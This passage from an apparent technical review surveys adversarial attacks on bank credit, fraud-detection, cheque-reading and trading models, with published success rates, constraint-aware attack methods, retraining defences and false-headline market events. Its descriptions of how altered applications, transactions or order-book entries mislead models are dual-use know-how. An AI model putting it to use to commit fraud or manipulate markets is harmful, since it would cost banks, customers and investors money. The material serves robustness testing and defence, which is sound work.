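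The search also had access to the model's estimated probability for every variant, while a customer would see only whether a payment went through. It used 400,000 scores for one request, 40 in each of 10,000 generations, which is about as many as the bank's system had handled in its first 30 months. Even if a few hundred generations were enough, an outsider could not try thousands of overdrafts on a real account without someone noticing.

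A valid record may not be feasible in practice. The rules show only that the numbers fit together. Someone would still have to get the false values into the bank's data, perhaps by forging a payslip or moving money between accounts, and the study does not estimate how difficult that would be for each of the 16 features. But the researchers ran the search only once per request, and they note that more time could produce more successes. So 8.45% does not measure the chance that a real fraud would work, and the model could be weaker than that figure suggests.

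### What retraining changed

The researchers retrained the model with 4,000 of the altered requests, all labelled for rejection. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new starting requests, and it found no valid case that the retrained model would approve. The true success rate of this particular search is therefore probably below 0.1%.

The retrained model resisted the same attack well, but the paper does not report how it handled ordinary requests. A model could resist the attack simply by rejecting more customers. The researchers had the bank run the retrained model alongside the original and treat a request as suspicious if the original approved it but the retrained model rejected it. In all other cases, the original model's decision stood. This limits the harm from a poor retrained model, though it still creates work if the two disagree often.

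Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, returned to the bank with a newer attack and 1,093,587 of its records. His models were five types of neural network, not the random forest in use. He measured the share of records in the rejected class that each network correctly rejected, with and without an attack:

| Network | Unaltered: before and after retraining | Under attack: before and after retraining |
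|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3%, 75.8% | 43.3%, 75.5% |
| STG | 73.4%, 77.5% | 73.0%, 77.4% |
| TabNet | 78.3%, 0.8% | 26.2%, 0.8% |
| TabTransformer | 23.6%, 13.6% | 19.2%, 10.5% |
| VIME | 73.9%, 72.7% | 8.1%, 1.2% |

Retraining protected RLN almost completely, but it made TabNet approve nearly everything it should have rejected. STG was already largely resistant before retraining. The success with the random forest in 2020 therefore does not show that retraining works in general, and a bank also has to test the retrained model on ordinary records.

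Repairing a model also takes time. In separate experiments on keeping the bank's models up to date, Simonetto allowed 10 days for outcomes to arrive and 28 days to check and deploy a new model. With those delays, a weakness that the bank first discovered through unpaid overdrafts would remain exploitable for more than five weeks.

### Why a low decision threshold defeated standard tools

Fraud models often stop transactions that are probably genuine. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with a 20% estimated chance of fraud is 200 times as risky as the average, and a company may well want someone to review it. The decision threshold is therefore usually far below 0.5.

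Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, ran into this problem at Sony when they used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library that Ghamizi and colleagues had also used. Its attacks stop once the fraud score falls below 0.5, which suits many image classifiers but not a fraud model with a lower threshold. The tool would count an altered transaction with a score of 0.4 as a success, although the company would still stop it.

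Their published experiments use a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them classed as risky. They trained a model with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier mistakes, and set the threshold at 0.192. On validation data, this threshold caught 95% of the risky applications, up from 38% before the adjustment. But the share of flagged applications that were actually risky fell from 67% to 43%.

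On test data, the model correctly flagged 82 risky applications. Three attacks from the unmodified library failed on all 82, but once the researchers gave them the correct threshold, all three succeeded every time against the same model. The initial 0% success rate therefore reflected a mistake in the testing tool and would have given a lender false reassurance.

### One changed field on a loan application

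In one case, the attack changed only the applicant's checking account status, from code A12 to code A14.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Decision at 0.192 | Reject | Accept |
| Decision at 0.5 | Accept | Accept |

The score fell by 0.148, and a fall of just over 0.083 would have changed the decision. The standard tool was no use here because the original application already passes at a threshold of 0.5, which leaves nothing to attack.

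The model did not necessarily make a mistake. A sticker doesn't change what a stop sign means, so a model that reads the sign differently is wrong, but a changed account status describes a different applicant, who may be more likely to repay. The model may have responded sensibly to false information, in which case better document checks would help more than a better model. Cartella et al. and Ghamizi et al. both assume that the altered case deserves the same decision as the original. That is reasonable when someone lies on a form, but it leaves open whether the fault is in the model or in the bank's checks on its data.

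A lender that relies on the application form may not notice if an applicant misstates the status of their bank account, but a bank that holds the account can look it up.

### Fixed fields and fields that staff check

The first successful attacks often produced impossible values. With one method, 87% of the generated values were unrealistic, such as a negative number in a field that allows only positive ones. The researchers added corrections for each type of field, which removed these values without reducing the success rate.

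They also kept four of the 20 fields fixed because they assumed an attacker could not directly change them: credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. A test for discrimination would change some of these fields on purpose. Even with all four fixed, every attack succeeded on all 82 applications.

To account for human review, they assumed that staff would mainly check ten of the 20 fields, including the purpose of the loan and the amount. They then changed how the attacks measure distance, so that altering a checked field counted as a larger change, particularly if the field also mattered to the model. The table shows how many checked fields the attacks changed across the 82 applications, out of a possible 820.

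| Attack method | Ordinary distance | Distance adjusted for staff checks | Adjusted distance, with fixed fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The paper emphasizes a reduction of up to 64%, but that figure comes from the Boundary method, and the reduction was about 16% for the other two methods. ZOO changed fewer checked fields without the adjustment than Boundary did with it, so the choice of attack mattered more than the adjustment.

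In the final version, ZOO still changed an average of almost two checked fields per application, so a reviewer would often have had an altered field to find. The study cannot show how often reviewers would have noticed the changes, because none took part. They might have missed a changed loan purpose, for example, since it can look ordinary to someone who has not seen the original form.

### Six of 44 transactions on a production system

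The German loan model was only a research model, so Cartella and colleagues repeated the process on a production system. They prepared 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a surrogate model and submitted them to the production model, which gave 35 of them (80%) a lower risk score than the original transaction. It classed six of the 44 (13.6%) as safe and accepted them without a human check.

The sample is too small for a precise rate. A standard 95% interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, known as the Wilson interval, is

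$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson confidence interval, with $\hat{p} = 6/44$, $n = 44$ and $z = 1.96$, runs from 6.4% to 26.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be half the reported one or almost twice as high. The calculation assumes that the 44 cases are independent. If many were variations on one fraud, the uncertainty would be greater.

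Transfer probably explains part of the drop from 100% to 13.6%, as it did when traffic signs prepared on public detectors were tested on production cars. The researchers attacked the loan model directly but could only approach the production system through a surrogate. The loan and production experiments also used different data and models, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop is due to transfer.

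At least 29 transactions scored lower but were still not accepted. The researchers suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate to allow for differences between the two models. If that worked, the 13.6% figure would understate what the same people could achieve with a second attempt.

### What Sony did not disclose

Sony withheld all details of the production system, citing confidentiality and the economic danger of revealing its weaknesses. As a result, outsiders can't tell what kind of transaction the system handles, which fields changed, how large the sums were, or whether Sony later fixed the weakness.

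The researchers do not report how many of the 44 original transactions the production system would have accepted. If it would have accepted two of them anyway, the alterations could have caused at most four of the six acceptances. They also do not say whether any money or goods changed hands. Submitting cases to a system in production fits the second grade of evidence, but nobody outside Sony can repeat the test.

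The gaps have already caused some confusion. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), a critique with a co-author from the payments company Worldline, describes the target of Sony's attacks as an insurance fraud system, although Sony's paper does not identify it as one.

There is little public evidence on card fraud in particular. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents a new attack on card-fraud detection, cites only a handful of earlier studies and notes that the main ones tested the same detection engine, BankSealer. Its own tests use real and synthetic datasets, so they don't show how often such an attack would get past a payment company's complete system.

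### Altered cheques

In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) tested commercial cheque-reading software, licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks, on altered black-and-white cheque images. The software misread 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), and the same interval formula gives a range of about 11% to 25%. The lead institution, Robust Intelligence, is an AI security company with an interest in showing that such weaknesses exist.

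The doubt about the loan application does not apply here, because the alteration does not change the amount written on the cheque. If a person still reads $100 and the software reads $900, the software is wrong.

The software reads the amount twice, once in digits and once in words, and flags the cheque if the two disagree. An attack must therefore produce the same wrong amount in both places. If an alteration made each reading wrong half the time, independently, both would be wrong on only a quarter of cheques, and many of those wrong amounts would not match. The researchers also attacked Tesseract, a public text reader, without this double check, and changing a single pixel was often enough to turn one English word into another. The check made the commercial software much harder to mislead. However, the researchers ran the software themselves and not inside a bank, where other controls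 might have stopped a false deposit.

### When human review helps

At BGL BNP Paribas, staff reviewed only the requests that the model would have rejected. This protected customers from wrong rejections, but no employee saw an altered request that the model approved. The bank would discover the mistake only when the customer failed to repay.

CoEvA2 pushed every successful overdraft to the largest amount the system allowed, so a rule that staff review the largest approvals would have let them see all of these overdrafts. An attacker who knew the rule could ask for less, but would also gain less from each attempt.

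Human review of card payments often comes after the first decision, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators may block a card some time after the system has accepted a payment. The six acceptances at Sony therefore show that the transactions passed the automatic check, but not that a fraudster could have kept using the same method. The delay also makes it harder for an attacker to learn what works, since an accepted payment may still lead to a blocked card.

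Lunghi and colleagues also criticize attacks that change a model's calculated features directly. Suppose a card's last nine payments were $40 each and the tenth is $600. The average over ten payments is $96. Reducing the tenth payment to $300 lowers the average to $66, so an attacker cannot set the payment and the average independently. Customers and fraudsters usually don't know other features, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. A realistic test should alter the transactions and let the company's software recalculate the features.

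They warn against overestimating the threat as well as underestimating it. Defences usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so a bank that protects itself against an unlikely attack may block more genuine payments every day or miss more ordinary fraud.

### Cloned voices

Some banks identify callers by comparing their voice with a stored recording. Adding telephone noise to the real customer's voice is an ordinary perturbation, and it tests whether the system still recognizes the customer. Playing a cloned voice tests whether the system accepts an impostor. This is a boundary case for perturbation testing, because it replaces the input with new audio instead of slightly changing it.

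Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushing pace on need for advanced deepfake detection tools* covers a student researcher's paper on the limits of voice-based authentication, but reports no test on a bank. Reported losses from cloned voices do not necessarily involve automated checks. According to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*, the Italian private bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108 million after a message impersonating the group's chief executive and a call that imitated a lawyer's voice. The message and call deceived people, so the loss is not evidence of how well a voice-recognition system would have performed.

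## How is the testing of credit and fraud models automated?

Automated tools generate thousands of altered loan applications or payments, check whether each one could exist, and count how many change the model's decision. That count depends heavily on how the tool handles the rules that valid data must follow. Most of the evidence falls in the fourth evidence grade because it comes from models that researchers trained on public data, often loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club.

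### One application from start to finish

In an invented example, an applicant earns $4,000 a month and repays $1,600 of debt, a debt ratio of 0.40. The model estimates a 22% risk of default, and the bank rejects any application above 20%.

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Declare field types and rules | Income is a positive number, and the debt ratio equals repayments divided by income |
| Mark the changeable fields | The applicant can misstate income and repayments, but not the credit bureau's record |
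| Generate a case | Repayments fall from $1,600 to $1,400 |
| Recompute derived fields | The debt ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.35 |
| Score the case | The estimated risk falls from 22% to 19% |
| Apply the business threshold | The decision changes from reject to approve |
| Compare model versions | The next version gives the same case 21% and still rejects it |

The first two steps require judgement. Marking a field as changeable when applicants can't influence it makes the model look weaker than it is, while rules that are too strict hide failures. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) locked 19 fields in their Lending Club data that the lender controls and limited every field to the range in the training data. Their tests therefore exclude applicants who earn slightly more than anyone in that data,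 although such people could easily apply.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues turn each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows the more the record violates it.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two values must be equal | The difference between them | A stated ratio of 0.35 when repayments divided by income is 0.40: 0.05 |
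| One value must not exceed another | The excess, or zero | 12 open accounts out of 10 accounts in total: 2 |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty | A term of 40 months when only 36 or 60 is allowed: 4 |
| Both rules must hold | The sum of the penalties | The two previous errors together: 6 |

A rule's wording affects its weight in the sum of penalties. If the tester writes the first rule as "repayments equal the ratio times income", the same record has a penalty of $1,600 minus $1,400, or 200, instead of 0.05. That rule would then outweigh all the others, so a tester should put the rules on a common scale before adding the penalties.

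### C-PGD and MoEvA2

C-PGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, uses these penalties in a gradient-based attack. It adjusts the changeable fields step by step to increase

$$\text{loss}(x) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is for the altered record $x$, and the sum covers all the rules. The attack also keeps $x$ within a fixed distance of the original.

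For the debt ratio, the penalty is $|r - m/i|$, where $r$ is the ratio, $m$ is monthly repayments and $i$ is income. Suppose that lowering only the ratio from 0.40 to 0.35 raises the loss by 0.03. The penalty is 0.05, so the total falls by 0.02 and the change isn't worthwhile. If repayments also fall to $1,400, the penalty disappears and, assuming the loss still rises by 0.03, the change becomes worthwhile. Some rules, such as one requiring a loan term of either 36 or 60 months, do not give the attack a useful direction, so C-PGD corrects the fields in those rules after each step.

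MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that treats the same total penalty as one of three objectives. The other two are the model's risk score and the distance from the original, and the search tries to reduce all three. CoEvA2, the search used on the bank's overdraft model in Luxembourg, added its aims together with weights chosen for that bank. MoEvA2 avoids weights by comparing variants on each objective separately:

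| Variant | Risk score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A is better than C in every column, so C ranks below A. Neither A nor B is better than the other in every column, so the search keeps both. B breaks a rule, but its low score makes it a promising parent for the next generation. The search begins with copies of the original record, which obeys every rule.

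The researchers tested these attacks on a neural network that predicts default, using 4,000 defaulted Lending Club loans. The table also includes ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignores the rules.

| Attack | Found a valid record | Misled the model | Did both with one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, corrected afterwards by a mathematical solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
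| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

Correcting the records afterwards failed because the few that became valid no longer misled the model. C-PGD's two aims, keeping records valid and misleading the model, also seem to have conflicted. Only 9.85% of its attempts achieved both, compared with the 13.6% or so expected if the two were unrelated.

MoEvA2 also succeeded on 41.51% of loans against a random forest. Both MoEvA2 and CoEvA2 need the model's score for every variant, and C-PGD also needs the model's internals, so these rates don't estimate how often fraud would succeed.

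As a defence, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues added artificial fields to each record. Each artificial field shows whether exactly one of two other fields is above its average, and a new rule requires that value to remain correct. This reduced MoEvA2's success rate against the neural network from 97.48% to 80.43%. The defence may be weaker in practice, because a bank's software would calculate the artificial fields correctly from whatever the applicant entered.

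### The Constrained Adaptive Attack and TabularBench

Gradient attacks are faster than evolutionary searches but fail more often. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines the two. Its attack, CAA, first runs CAPGD, an improved version of the gradient attack C-PGD, then runs the evolutionary search MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed.

CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls and carries some of each step's direction into the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first run produces only invalid records. It also recomputes linked fields after every step. In the example, it would overwrite the debt ratio with repayments divided by income.

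The table shows the share of defaulting Lending Club loans that five neural networks still identified under attack. Simonetto tested the same five types of network on the Luxembourg bank's records.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Time for MoEvA2 and CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 s, 83 s |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 s, 10 s |
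| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s, 13 s |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s, 57 s |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 s, 23 s |

The networks perform almost equally well without an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show that STG is much harder to mislead than the others. CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 6.3% when it recomputed linked fields at every step, but only to 30.4% when it did not.

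Running a search for longer does not always help. On TabTransformer, MoEvA2 found more successful cases in 100 generations than in 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the search discarding valid cases as it went on. A population ten times larger solved the problem, but it would be simpler to save each success as soon as the search finds it.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used CAA to attack more than 200 models so that such results could be compared. The benchmark covers five scenarios from finance, healthcare and security, and seven defences adapted from image recognition. It also compares training with and without synthetic records, and other researchers can submit new models and defences. It covers only neural networks, but Zeng and colleagues point out that many companies still use decision trees for fraud and credit risk. CAPGD can't attack tree models directly because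 they have no gradient to follow.

### One altered payment changes many features

Testing fraud models requires recalculating more inputs than testing most loan models, because many of a fraud model's inputs summarize earlier payments. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) studied this at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their method, *attack propagation*, alters only the raw transaction, such as its amount or time, and then updates the features calculated from it.

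In their example, a card's payments over the last hour total $1,200, including the current payment of $100. If the current payment falls to $50, the total becomes $1,150. The average payment also changes, as in the ten-payment example in the previous section, and so does any feature that compares the payment with that average. Later totals are affected too. If the customer spends another $80 a few minutes later, the new hourly total is $1,230 instead of $1,280, as long as no earlier payment has dropped out of the hour.

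Changing the time of a payment is harder to handle, because the time determines which other payments fall within the hour. Recalculating exactly would be slow, so Melo and colleagues trained separate models to estimate how a card's totals change. For busy merchants, where one payment hardly matters, they used a table of typical values at each time. They dropped the features they could not estimate well, and the fraud model performed about as well without them. Tests with altered times still took four times as long.

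They also replaced the usual measure of distance with a measure of what each change costs the fraudster, based on interviews with fraud experts. On a scale of 100, disguising a location costs 4 and switching to a completely different card costs 49. This is more realistic than treating every field alike, though the researchers call the values illustrative.

The data consisted of about 34 million online transactions from a real payment network, with around 250 features that experts had designed for a production system. The researchers trained the fraud model themselves, which puts the study between the third and fourth grades. Training on altered payments prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks, but it made the model perform 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments.

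### Discarding invalid cases or preventing them

FraudBench measures how much an attack's result depends on how the rules for valid records are handled. Zeng and colleagues compared three methods, keeping the model, data and size of change the same. The first lets the attack ignore the rules and discards invalid records at the end. The second corrects some of the linked fields after every step, and the third also locks the fields that an attacker can't change.

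On Lending Club data, the main rule links the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the term of $t$ months:

$$I = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack reduces the loan to $9,000, the instalment must become $298.93. An attack that adjusts each field separately will almost never produce the matching instalment by chance.

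The table shows the average number of valid records that changed a neural network's decision under CAPGD.

| Data | Invalid records discarded | Linked fields corrected | Corrected, with fixed fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Locking the fixed fields increased the successes on the loans because it kept the altered records from breaking some other rule. According to the paper's percentages, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions whether or not those fields were locked. With all fields open, about a quarter of those records broke such a rule.

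On the IEEE-CIS payments, the model relies mostly on fields that an attacker can't change, so locking those fields prevented nearly all the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues also used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds the model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The score fell from 0.433 to 0.075 when the attack ignored the rules, but only to 0.412 when the attack obeyed them and left the fixed fields alone. A tester who ignored the rules would have concluded that the model was nearly useless under attack. On the loans, the score fell from 0.308 to 0.105 whether or not the attack followed these restrictions, so that model was vulnerable even to realistic attacks.

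The 3.7 figure partly reflects the choice of attack, because some attacks leave far more records than others once invalid ones are discarded. Only 0.1% of the loan records altered by CAPGD were valid, compared with 38.9% for Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

The method can also affect which model a bank would choose. Of three models tested on IEEE-CIS data, the neural network withstood Square Attack best before filtering and worst afterwards. But its score after filtering, 0.432, is nearly the same as its score without an attack, so the second ranking mostly reflects ordinary performance. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced, so FraudBench does not show how well tree models resist attacks designed to produce valid records.

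### Does training on one attack protect against others?

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models on one type of attack and tested them on others. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and three types of model. Altered applications made up 20% of the training data for each retrained version.

Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, follow the model's gradient and gave nearly identical results. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their highest or lowest values. The table shows the share of defaults that one model, a transformer, identified.

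| Training data | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| With salt-and-pepper | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| With a mixture | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

FGSM training helped against DeepFool but made the model identify fewer defaults under salt-and-pepper noise. The mixture gave the most balanced results, but it included every attack in the test, so the test did not measure protection against new attacks.

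The study reports little loss of performance on unaltered loans, and FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on them from 82.4% to 84.6%. But accuracy gives equal weight to missed defaults and wrongly flagged good loans. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the retrained model missed roughly 900 more defaults and wrongly flagged about 2,300 fewer good loans. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each mistake costs the lender. The model's ability to rank loans by risk hardly changed, so a lower threshold for flagging loans could probably catch most of the missed defaults.

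The 94.4% is suspiciously high, because the model found altered defaults much more easily than ordinary ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognize. The results for repaid loans are identical with and without FGSM, which suggests that the test altered only defaults. If so, any trace of alteration would identify a loan as a default. A real applicant who exaggerates their income wouldn't leave the same trace, so the true protection is probably lower.

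The attacks could change only six fields, including income and the debt ratio, but the study describes no rule linking those two, so some altered applications may be impossible. The models' ordinary results also need checking, because they ranked a random repaid loan as safer than a random defaulted loan about 90% of the time, compared with 72% for the models in the C-PGD study. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from another lender, Prosper, and found the same pattern of protection, although the models ranked those loans less accurately.

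### Testing business expectations

Testers use attacks to find records that mislead a model, but a bank also wants to know whether its model responds sensibly to ordinary changes. Metamorphic tests can check this on thousands of applications.

A lower score after an apparent improvement may still be correct, as these invented examples show:

| Change | Expected effect on the score | Why a lower score could be right |
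|---|---|---|
| Monthly repayments fall | No decrease | The applicant has spread the debt over more years and will pay more interest |
| Stated income rises | No decrease | The new figure is implausible for the applicant's job |
| The applicant closes an unused credit card | No decrease | The applicant now uses a larger share of the available credit |
| The form gives the same income per year instead of per month | No change | It could not be, because the information is the same |

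Suppose an applicant has two credit cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $3,000 on one and nothing on the other. Closing the unused card raises the share of available credit in use from 30% to 60%. If the lender's records show that customers who use more of their credit default more often, the model may be right to predict a higher risk, contrary to the test's expectation.

A useful relation therefore has to state what stays the same. "Lower repayments should not reduce the score" is too vague. Adding "for the same remaining debt, income and term" is better, but repayments can then be lower only if the interest rate also falls.

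A bank may keep an expectation even if the data contradict it, for example because it doesn't want to explain to customers that paying off a debt made them less creditworthy. A violation of that expectation then shows that the model conflicts with the bank's policy, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Some software can force a model's score to move in only one direction as a given field changes. The bank should still test such a model, because a change in one field can affect others that have no such restriction.

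### Comparing versions before release

Each new version of a model should be tested on the old altered cases and with a new attack. The old cases show whether earlier weaknesses have returned, but a new attack is also needed because they were made for a different model. When Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their Lending Club network on MoEvA2's cases, a new MoEvA2 search still succeeded on 85.20% of loans. Melo and colleagues attack every updated model again during training, and continue until its performance stops improving.

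The comparison should use decisions rather than scores, since the two versions may score on different scales. It should also account for how many people each version approves. Suppose the old version approves 60% of ordinary applications and 10% of altered ones, while the new version approves 50% and 6%. The drop to 6% may only mean that the new version is stricter with all applications. To find out, the tester can adjust the new version's threshold until it also approves 60% of ordinary applications, then run the attack again.

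An attack's success rate can be misleading on its own. Retraining ruined TabNet on Lending Club loans, much as it had on the Luxembourg bank's records. In Simonetto and colleagues' test, the retrained model's detection of ordinary defaults fell from 67.4% to zero. CAA starts only from defaults that the model correctly identifies, so it had no cases to attack. A release test that counted only successful attacks would have given this model a perfect result.

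## How do trading systems respond to false news and altered data?

In experiments, false news and altered market data often change what automated trading systems predict or buy. False headlines have also moved real markets, but published accounts do not show how much of that movement machine learning caused. In the clearest case involving a firm's own trading models, the cause was an employee's changes to the models themselves.

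### False headlines in 2013 and 2025

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the resulting fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, erased $136 billion within three minutes. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure but says the fall took 60 seconds. Both papers rely on earlier accounts and agree only on the amount, so the size of the fall is better established than its speed.

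On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling over President Trump's planned tariffs when a false headline about a 90-day pause spread. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports that someone apparently misinterpreted a comment by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as news of the pause. According to NPR (2025), the claim was spread by an X account with more than 850,000 followers, called Walter Bloomberg but unconnected to Bloomberg News. CNBC showed it on screen, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. A reader who saw all three might have thought they confirmed the news independently, although they repeated the same mistake.

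The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that day before it rose to 3.4% above its previous close. Mint reports that the index gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. and lost all of it by 10:41, after the White House denied the story. It closed 0.2% lower. PolitiFact notes that CNBC's reporters had said on air that the White House had not confirmed the news, and that the network corrected it within about 20 minutes.

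Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the market swing to headlines that triggered high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within fractions of a second. This does not establish that machine learning played a role, because such a program can follow a hand-written rule, such as buying whenever the index rises 0.5% in ten seconds, without reading any news. People were also watching the headline. NDTV describes a trader who thought the report was false but then watched prices soar.

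To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know who or what placed each order, and why. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved in 2013.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is an investment firm that trades with computer models. In a 2025 case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of these models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate written procedures for dealing with the vulnerabilities, and that it failed to supervise an employee whose unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models affected its investment decisions.

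Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to a $90 million civil penalty. Only the repayment gives some idea of the harm to clients, partly because the penalty also covers a breach of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

This was a fault inside the system. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the unauthorised change is the fault, the wrong value in the model is the error, and the resulting investment decision is the failure. Like a flipped weight in a neural network, the changed setting persists until someone corrects it.

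Perturbing a model's inputs could easily miss an unauthorized change to its settings. Suppose a model should buy a share only when it predicts a gain above 0.5%, and an employee lowers the limit to 0.2%. A tester alters the price data slightly, and the predicted gain moves from 0.30% to 0.31%. The model buys in both cases, so the test passes, although the approved model would not have bought in either case. Comparing the model's settings with the approved ones would reveal the change.

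### Altered orders on a stock exchange

An *order book* lists how many shares traders are waiting to buy or sell at each price on an exchange. Anyone who places an order changes the data that other traders' software receives. This is more direct than altering a road sign, because every model receives the order exactly as placed, whereas the image of a sign varies with the weather and the camera angle.

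Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested this on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They summarised the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices at each moment as a size-weighted average:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $p_i$ is a price and $s_i$ is the number of shares on offer or in demand at that price. Suppose the book contains only 1,000 shares wanted at $9.00 and 1,000 for sale at $9.02. The average is $9.01. If someone offers another 500 shares at $9.02, it rises to $9.012, although no share has changed hands.

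The models took one minute of these averages as input and predicted whether the price would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later. A random guess would be right a third of the time, and the models did only slightly better. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a neural network with four hidden layers.

| Stock | Unaltered data | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average capital for the chosen orders |
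|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

The random orders required more than $2 million of capital and did little damage, while the chosen orders made up only 0.4% of the shares on the order book for Ford and General Electric. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less. Each added share therefore changed the average by a larger amount, so the orders could not be adjusted as precisely.

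These results assume that the attacker knows the model and can see the whole minute of data before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues call this entirely unrealistic, so they also used one model and past data to prepare a fixed set of orders, then applied it to later data and other models. For Ford stock, orders prepared on the neural network produced the intended false prediction in 36.1% of cases on that network, 11.9% on a simple linear model and 40.5% on an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. The LSTM had been the hardest to attack directly, so testing only direct attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

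The percentages count only cases that the model originally predicted correctly. Because the models' accuracy was so close to chance, some of those correct predictions were probably luck, and a small change may be enough to reverse them.

The experiment also simplifies the market. The attacker's orders stay on the book until any trade occurs at their price, and the simulation then treats them as filled. In reality, an order may have to wait behind earlier ones at the same price, and other traders might react to it. The average cost to the attacker was below $1, excluding fees, but the researchers did not calculate the victim's losses because their models predict prices without deciding what to trade. Some of the attacks resembled *spoofing*, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. Spoofing is illegal in the United States.

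*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) also tested one reusable perturbation on three prediction models. It assumes the attacker can manipulate the market data stream, which requires more access than placing an order.

### One changed word in a tweet

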